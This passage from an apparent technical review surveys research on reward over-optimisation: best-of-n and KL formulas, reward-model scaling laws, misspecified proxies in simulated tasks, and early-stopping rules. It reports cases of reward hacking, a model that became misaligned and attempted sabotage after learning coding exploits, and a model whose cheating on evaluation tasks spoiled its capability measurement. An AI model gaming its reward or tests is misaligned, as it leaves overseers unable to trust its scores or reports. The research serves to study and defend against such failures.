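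Nayebi describes the game as a best case because its agents are rational and want to agree, and he argues that whatever is inefficient there will be worse in practice. This is reasonable as far as the agents are concerned, but he proves his lower bounds for objectives and starting probabilities chosen to be as difficult as possible, and real tasks may be easier. Real oversight also may not require agreement. Nayebi presents debate as a special case in which the two debaters have to agree exactly, but in Irving and colleagues' game, the judge can reach the right verdict while the debaters keep contradicting each other. So a lower bound on the communication needed for agreement doesn't automatically apply to a method that only needs a correct verdict.

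Nayebi's game also leaves out the step from judgement to action. Alignment is complete once the expected scores match, so the game can't represent a system that predicts its owner's judgement accurately but acts on something else.

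## Experiments and training records on what search finds

The theories of bounded agents don't predict how close a training run will come to the highest proxy score, or what will happen to the true score along the way. Researchers can measure the true score in experiments where they know the true reward and control how hard the agent optimises the proxy. In these experiments, the true score often rises at first and then falls, sometimes long before the agent reaches the highest proxy score. Large models also find flawed policies that score highly in ordinary training and testing.

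### Picking the best of many answers

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and checking it thoroughly would take many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

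The simplest way to optimise against such a proxy is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To describe how far this moves the model from its original behaviour, researchers use the KL divergence,

D = Σ π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after selection. The sum runs over all possible answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A quantiliser that keeps the top 1% of answers has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

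For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula

D = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.93 for n = 1,024. Beyond the first few answers, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains a proof that the formula is an upper limit and not always the exact value. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers the developer samples.

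Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score follows the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β, when the divergence is four times as large as at the peak. The table uses made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers sampled, n | Divergence in nats | Gain in gold score |
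|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

In this example, a developer who samples 1,000 answers per question has passed the peak but lost little of the gain. Losing all of it takes 24 million answers per question, so the number of answers needed protects against the worst of the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it with 60,000.

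The curve averages over many questions, and individual questions can behave differently. One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

### Why the true score falls

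Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of any gain in proxy score is then a real gain, and the other half is noise. Stronger selection makes the proxy overstate the true score by more, but the true score keeps rising.

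Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold scores to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so gold scores fell more slowly with them. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

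They also optimised the same kind of proxy with reinforcement learning, where the gold score followed a different curve:

R = d(α − β log d).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers in place of a gold reward model.

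Reinforcement learning changes how much computation it takes to move a given distance. With best-of-n, doubling d quadruples the divergence, which is why the table goes from 148 answers to 24 million. In reinforcement learning without a penalty for divergence, each step starts from the policy the last step produced. Gao and colleagues found that the divergence then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling d takes only about twice as many steps. A safety argument that relies on best-of-n needing too much computation to reach the bad answers therefore doesn't apply to a model trained by reinforcement learning.

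However, the two methods aren't equally dangerous at the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it, and it reached a higher maximum gold score. Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

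An overseer can respond by collecting new labels as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing the optimisation into k equal stages and training a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k. With made-up values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 10, a single stage ends 1.5 points below the starting score, while four stages end 5.4 points above it. They didn't test this prediction, and it must fail for large enough k, because βd log k grows without limit.

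None of these experiments found the answer with the highest possible proxy score. If an answer has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each can be any of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers, and 60,000 samples from a language model cover almost none of them. The gold score still started to fall, so over-optimisation doesn't require a near-optimal policy.

Gao and colleagues also described limits on what their results can predict. Their experiments used a gold reward model in place of human raters, so they leave out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and said the curves might not hold for models that could.

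### How far preference data can take a model

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the largest divergence that the developer allows.

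The formula comes from a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A question makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. Whatever policy an agent uses, its average gain is then at most

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The bound covers every policy that uses only the comparison data, including any that an agent with unlimited computation could find. As with the bounds of Marklund and colleagues and of Nayebi, the obstacle is missing information. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires multiplying log M by four, which means increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a trillion, for example.

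Aouad and colleagues also use the model to recommend optimising to a divergence of about log(pM), which best-of-n reaches with about 2.7 × pM answers. With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, this is about 8,000 answers. But nobody has measured p, and the gain they can guarantee depends on √M instead of M, so the right number could be much lower.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score when the labels were exact, and about 95 to 96% when random errors changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M instead of its square root fitted about equally well, so these results support slow growth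 more firmly than they support the exact formula.

The theory better explains why gains level off than why they turn into losses. The proof assumes that the proxy score for each answer is its expected true reward given the data. Maximising such a proxy never lowers the true reward on average, even with very little data. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models whose scores differ from this expected value.

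Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find each peak. A developer without a gold model would have to decide when to stop without seeing the gold score. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies by reinforcement learning, but they simulated its ideal result by giving more weight to answers with higher proxy scores.

### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the agent while keeping the proxy fixed. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

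More capable agents earned less true reward under five of the nine proxies. Under four of those, the true reward fell abruptly when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, the designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Small networks let a car merge from a slip road onto a motorway, which slows the other traffic a little, while larger networks keep the car on the slip road forever. This raises the average speed because most cars are already on the motorway, but it also raises the average journey time because the blocked car never reaches its destination.

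A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. This is a practical case of the earlier three-policy example, in which limited search hid a flaw until the agent had made enough draws. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, even after training, so that correlation didn't rule out the problem.

More capability didn't always lower the true reward. In one version of the Atari game, the proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and scored more points.

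Pan and colleagues define "optimization power" as the effective search space of policies, and vary it through network size, training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Training time is the closest of these to the amount of computation used in search. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks can represent more policies, and more precise actions allow new behaviour. The results therefore combine the effects of a larger policy set and a more thorough search.

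Gao and colleagues found no comparable danger from larger policies. For language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues compared agents after training, while Gao and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from an initial policy that already imitated people. Gao and colleagues also compared only two model sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

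To help the overseer, Pan and colleagues built three detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one from a small or medium-sized network. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. The detectors scored as high as 89% on some tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one of the five.

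### Stopping before the fall

Goodhart's law is the principle that when people make a measure a target, it stops being a good measure. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using environments small enough to calculate the best policy. They generated thousands of small grids, trees and random environments, each with a true reward and a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies.

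In 19.3% of 30,400 tests, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure on the proxy increased. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies that nearly all such proxies are hackable, meaning that they rank at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. The true reward falls only if optimisation moves from the better policy in such a pair towards the worse one, which evidently happens less often.

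An example with a robot shows how the fall happens. The robot has one hour, which it initially divides equally between standing idle, cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic. Its owner values an hour of cleaning the kitchen at 2 points and an hour of cleaning the attic at 1, but the proxy values the kitchen at 1 and the attic at 2.

| Stage | Idle | Kitchen | Attic | Proxy score | True score |
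|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min | 1 | 1 |
| The robot has used up its idle time | 0 | 20 min | 40 min | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| The robot has reached the proxy's maximum | 0 | 0 | 60 min | 2 | 1 |

The proxy rises fastest when the robot turns idle time into attic cleaning, which the owner also likes. After 20 minutes no idle time is left, so the robot can raise the proxy further only by taking time from the kitchen. Karwowski and colleagues give the same explanation for the fall in true reward in larger environments. A policy's visit counts lie inside a many-sided shape, and optimisation moves in a straight line until it reaches a side. It then has to follow that side, which may lower the true reward.

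They used this picture to derive a rule for stopping training early. A developer first estimates θ, the largest possible angle between the directions in which the proxy and the true reward increase fastest. The developer then stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest gain. In the robot's case θ is 60 degrees, so the threshold is 87% of the steepest gain. The proxy's gain is 100% of the steepest in the first stage and only 50% in the second, so training stops once the robot has used up its idle time.

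The rule prevented the fall in every test, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might start to fall. The robot stops with 1.33 points, although an hour in the kitchen would earn 2. If the developer underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

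Karwowski and colleagues set the "pressure" in these experiments by changing how strongly the agent prefers random behaviour, not by changing the amount of computation. They solved the problem with dynamic programming at every setting, so the tractability assumption is true in these environments by design. The experiments show that a policy can get worse for the owner on the way to an optimum that is easy to find, but not how long a real training run would take to get there.

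Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the angle with something easier to estimate, the correlation r between proxy and true reward in situations that a trusted reference policy visits. They train the agent for the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. Their guarantee, in standard deviations of true reward, is

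improvement ≥ r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

where m is the proxy gain in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's.

Suppose a system answers one question at a time, its proxy scores follow a bell curve, and r is 0.8. If it picks at random from the top half of the reference policy's answers, the true reward improves by at least 0.28 standard deviations. If it picks only from the top tenth, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. In tests on five simulated tasks, the method had better worst-case results than the earlier method from *Correlated Proxies*. As with quantilisation, the guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's search failing.

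### What large models have found

Researchers who train large models usually can't calculate the true reward, so their evidence comes from cases where someone noticed an undeserved high score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers, including 16 with new first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. The cases cover reinforcement learning, language models and scientific discovery. In several of them, the system satisfied the objective as written without doing what the developers wanted.

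The same kind of search also produced good surprises. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for an operator's mistake but that helped it win the game. Such cases are evidence against the idea that training finds only policies its designers could have foreseen. They don't show how often it finds harmful ones, because Dharna and colleagues chose the accounts for being surprising. They also don't show that any of the systems reached an optimum, since AlphaGo beat Lee even though no one had solved Go.

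Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest why training might find flawed policies first. A reward compresses many human concerns into one number, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. They argue that training moves towards the reward's blind spots because a high score takes less computation there than real success would. This matches the earlier example in which the flawed policy was common and the intended one rare, but it is a hypothesis. Testing it would require measuring the computation needed to find the flawed and the intended policy on the same task.

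MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied what happens after a model learns to exploit its reward (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They gave a model general knowledge of ways to exploit coding tasks, through documents or instructions, and then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to use the exploits and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, including by attempting sabotage. Safety training on ordinary conversations then improved its behaviour in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

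MacDiarmid and colleagues removed much of the search by telling the model about the exploits in advance, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much computation a model would need to discover them unaided. It is better evidence about whether trained models maximise their training reward. The sabotage earned no reward in the coding tasks, so a theorist who assumed that the trained model maximised its training reward would have had no reason to predict it. This fits Turner's view that training with a reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants the reward.

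### Scoring a model that cheats

A test score can also be a proxy. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

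The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating, as R&D World reported.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts. Counting every passed test as a success would imply that the model could do more than six weeks of full-time work. Discarding the cheating still left the estimate uncertain, because it also removed the results for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it.

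The results show that the model found ways to score well without doing what the testers wanted, and did so often enough to spoil the measurement. They show much less about how much computation the search takes. Once a model has cheated on a task, the testers can't tell from that attempt whether it could also have completed the task honestly, or how much more computation the honest solution would have taken.
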